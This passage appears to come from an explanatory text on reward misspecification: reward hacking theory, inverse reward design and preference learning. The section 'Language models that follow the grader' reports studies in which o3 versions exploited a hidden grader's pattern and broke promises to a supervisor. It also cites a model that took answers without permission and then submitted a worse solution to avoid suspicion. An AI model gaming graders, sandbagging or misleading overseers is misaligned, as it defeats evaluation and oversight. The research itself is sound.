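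Even the safe rows are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row, for example, the robot might choose between two plans, one of which uses a weighted coin tossed before it starts. Plan A is to clean only the attic, for a written return of 1 and a true return of 1. Plan B is to clean the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise do nothing, for a written return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.8. The written reward therefore ranks the two plans in the opposite order from the true reward.

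The same trick works on any tie. Suppose two policies have the same written return but one is truly better. Unless the written reward is constant, some third policy has a different written return. If that return is lower, mixing a little of the third policy into the better one leaves the worse policy with the higher written return. If it is higher, mixing a little into the worse one has the same effect. A small enough mixture leaves the true order unchanged. The argument also works when the policies tie under the true reward but not the written one. An unhackable pair of rewards must therefore rank all policies the same way, including ties, unless one of the rewards is constant.

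This proof does not cover policies that depend only on the current state, because they cannot remember a coin toss from the start of the run. Skalse and colleagues prove separately that the result also holds for these policies. Across all of them, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same condition applies when we consider only policies that score well on the written reward.

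The exception is a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans. Unhackable pairs that differ in a meaningful way always exist for such a set, because it may contain no policy close enough to a tie to break it in the wrong direction. This gives most modern agents little protection, since training adjusts their action probabilities by small amounts and so moves them through a continuous range of policies.

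The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair counts as hackable if even one possible switch between policies is harmful, though training may never make that switch. Four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm as the networks grew. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the reward function alone, so any assurance has to come from limits on the agent or on how hard it optimises.

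### Language models that follow the grader

The boat exploited one particular gap, but a language model can learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader checks and doing that. A grader is the automated process, often a hand-written program, that scores a model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

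Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On tests designed to expose reward-seeking, two of these versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. In one example, the model found a hidden grading program that checked for a particular pattern, and added code that contained the pattern but had nothing to do with the task. They chose such examples for their clarity. They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

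Counting such transcripts misses any model that follows the grader without writing down its reasons. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model also behaves exactly like one that shares their aims. Højmark and colleagues therefore separated the two experimentally:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents from which it would learn that its grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
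3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader regardless of which side it took. The documents about an honest grader suppressed this behaviour, but the documents about finishing the task did not create it, since the late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents.

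Højmark and colleagues described the grader's preferences in documents because a model that reads about them in its instructions may disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested. They found the same trend in 14 coding evaluations about harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied between evaluations. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users or developers, but its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

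A second experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The unmodified model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a copy trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

None of this shows how a released model behaves after safety training, but it weakens the case for the usual repair, which is to find the omission and add a term for it. If a car stops on the slip road, the designer can reward shorter commuting times instead. But if a model breaks promises and the designer adds a check for honesty, a reward-seeking model will keep its promises wherever it expects the check. It will pass the designer's tests for the same reason, so those tests are little evidence of what it does when nobody is grading.

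### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest changing how the agent interprets its reward function. Designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it provides evidence about what they want in those situations and almost no evidence about what they want in others. Singh and colleagues had asked which reward a designer should give to a limited agent. Inverse reward design addresses the reverse problem of inferring what a fallible designer wanted from the reward they wrote.

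The method describes a reward as a list of weights on measured features, such as the number of steps on grass. It updates the probability of each candidate for the true weights *w* by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*w* | *w̃*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ̃) / *Z*(*w*)

- *w̃*: the weights the designer wrote
- *M*: the environment the designer had in mind
- φ̃: the feature totals of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in *M*
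- *P*(*w*): the probability of *w* before seeing the written reward
- β: how good the designer is at choosing rewards
- *Z*(*w*): the same exponential added up over every reward the designer could have written

The product *w*·φ̃ is the return that the resulting behaviour would earn if *w* were the true weights, so candidate weights under which the designer chose well become more likely. Suppose the designer could write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. The better route is worth 1 and the other 0, and β is 2. If the designer wrote the reward for dirt, the probability that dirt is better rises from 50% to *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or 88%. With β at 0, it would stay at 50%.

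Suppose the robot later encounters lava, which did not exist where the designer worked. The robot's behaviour there included no steps on lava, so the weight on lava changes neither *w*·φ̃ nor *Z*(*w*), and the robot's probability distribution over that weight stays the same as before. A weight of zero on lava in the written reward gives no evidence about the true weight, because the designer had no reason to write anything else.

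The robot also needs a cautious way to plan. Suppose a step on dirt earns a reward of −1, and a step on lava is equally likely to earn −10, 0 or +10. The short route has two steps of dirt and one of lava, so it returns −12, −2 or +8, an average of −2. A detour over six steps of dirt returns −6. A robot that maximises the average return crosses the lava, while one that maximises the worst-case return takes the detour because −6 is better than −12.

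Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. The designer's reward came from examples of the familiar terrains, so the value it gave lava was arbitrary. The cautious robot entered lava in fewer runs than one that took the reward literally. Both did worse when a program first sorted each square into one of the known terrains, because the program could label lava as the target.

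In another test, which resembled the boat race, two sensors always gave matching readings in training, but on the new map some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot could head for these squares, while the cautious one went to the target that registered on both sensors.

The same caution would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold, because gold would be as unfamiliar as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the real benefit to come from letting the robot ask the designer about such things. The method also has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards, and it can only find a true reward that its list of features can express.

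In the firefighter simulation, going upstairs in the larger building had a default score of 0. If an agent using inverse reward design were told that the scores came from a fire on one floor, it would treat the value of going upstairs as unknown and could ask an officer about it.

### One reward for each environment

A designer can also reduce omissions by considering more situations. The difficulty is that an edit that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and leave the merging to a program. It treats each reward as independent evidence and multiplies the probabilities:

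*P*(θ | all written rewards) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(θ̃₁ | θ, *M*₁) × … × *P*(θ̃_N | θ, *M*_N)

Here θ is a candidate for the true weights and θ̃ᵢ is the reward written for environment *M*ᵢ.

Suppose a robot arm must keep away from a vase and a table in one room, and from a person and a table in another. The designer gives the vase a weight of 5 and the table 1 in the first room, and the person 8 and the table 2 in the second. The program looks for a single set of weights under which the arm's paths in both rooms would be good, such as 5 for the vase, 4 for the person and 1 for the table. Averaging the designer's weights would make little sense, since the first room contains no person and the weights in the two rooms are on different scales.

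Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. On average, working on environments separately took 51.4% less time. The resulting rewards also had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is the true return lost by not behaving optimally. Participants rated the separate process much easier.

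Further experiments on a wider range of grid maps gave smaller gains, averaging 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every map contained all five, each small problem was as hard as the whole. Both methods were easy when each map had only two. The method saved time with five maps, but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

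The researchers showed participants the ideal path and asked them to reproduce it, so participants did not have to decide what good behaviour was. A real designer would have to imagine that path and might forget the vase. The method can't supply a feature that is missing from every environment. In these experiments the robot also planned with the average of the likely rewards, without the caution that protected the robot in Lavaland. Ratner and colleagues note that a designer could combine the method with cautious planning.

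### Learning the scores from comparisons

Instead of writing scores, a designer can ask people which of two runs was better and let a program work the scores out. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did this for the firefighter, one value at a time. They generated 10,000 pairs of simulated runs, each 50 actions long. For each pair, the program received a number showing how strongly the first run was better:

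*y* = exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*A*′))

where *A* and *A*′ are the two runs' total scores on the value. Equal runs give 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 0.2 gives 0.55. A neural network then assigned a score to every action in every state, and training adjusted these scores until the totals reproduced the values of *y*.

The learned scores ordered about 99% of new pairs correctly. A second program also used the behaviour of simulated firefighters to recover how they weighted the two values. For example, it estimated true weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800. Weights were harder to recover in Roadworld, where fast roads also save fuel. One driver's true weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the estimates were 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimated weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences.

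No firefighter took part in the experiment; a program calculated every comparison from the hand-written table, which supplied the "true" scores. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a known table, but not that it can learn what a fire brigade values. People would also give far fewer than 10,000 answers, and could hardly tell a preference of 0.55 from one of 0.6. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each run on a simple scale and calculating *y* from the ratings.

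Real officers might notice things the table omits, but the network could not always use them, because its only inputs are the action and six facts about the state, such as the intensity of the fire. If an officer preferred a run because the firefighter had gone first to an elderly resident, training would link the preference to one of those facts instead. When the scores are learned, nobody has to choose +0.8, but someone still has to choose the network's inputs.

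In a second 2026 study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested what happens when an agent trains on learned scores. They simulated 15 firefighters who weighted the values in five different ways. The firefighters could say only which of two runs they preferred, or that they were indifferent. One method learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Two others also collected new comparisons during training, using the agent's own runs.

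| Method | Preferences predicted | Largest shortfall in return |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons | 91.5% | 45.1 |
| New comparisons, existing method | 92.2% | 0.67 |
| New comparisons, their method | 96.8% | 0.12 |

The shortfall is how far the resulting policies fell below the best possible ones, at the weighting of the two values where the gap was largest. The first two methods predicted preferences almost equally well, yet agents trained on the first method's scores performed terribly. The first method's comparisons came from competent and random firefighters, and presumably did not cover the runs that its mistaken scores produced. Asking people about the agent's latest behaviour lets them correct an error once the agent starts to exploit it. In this study a program answered those questions from the known table, whereas fire officers would have to watch the runs.
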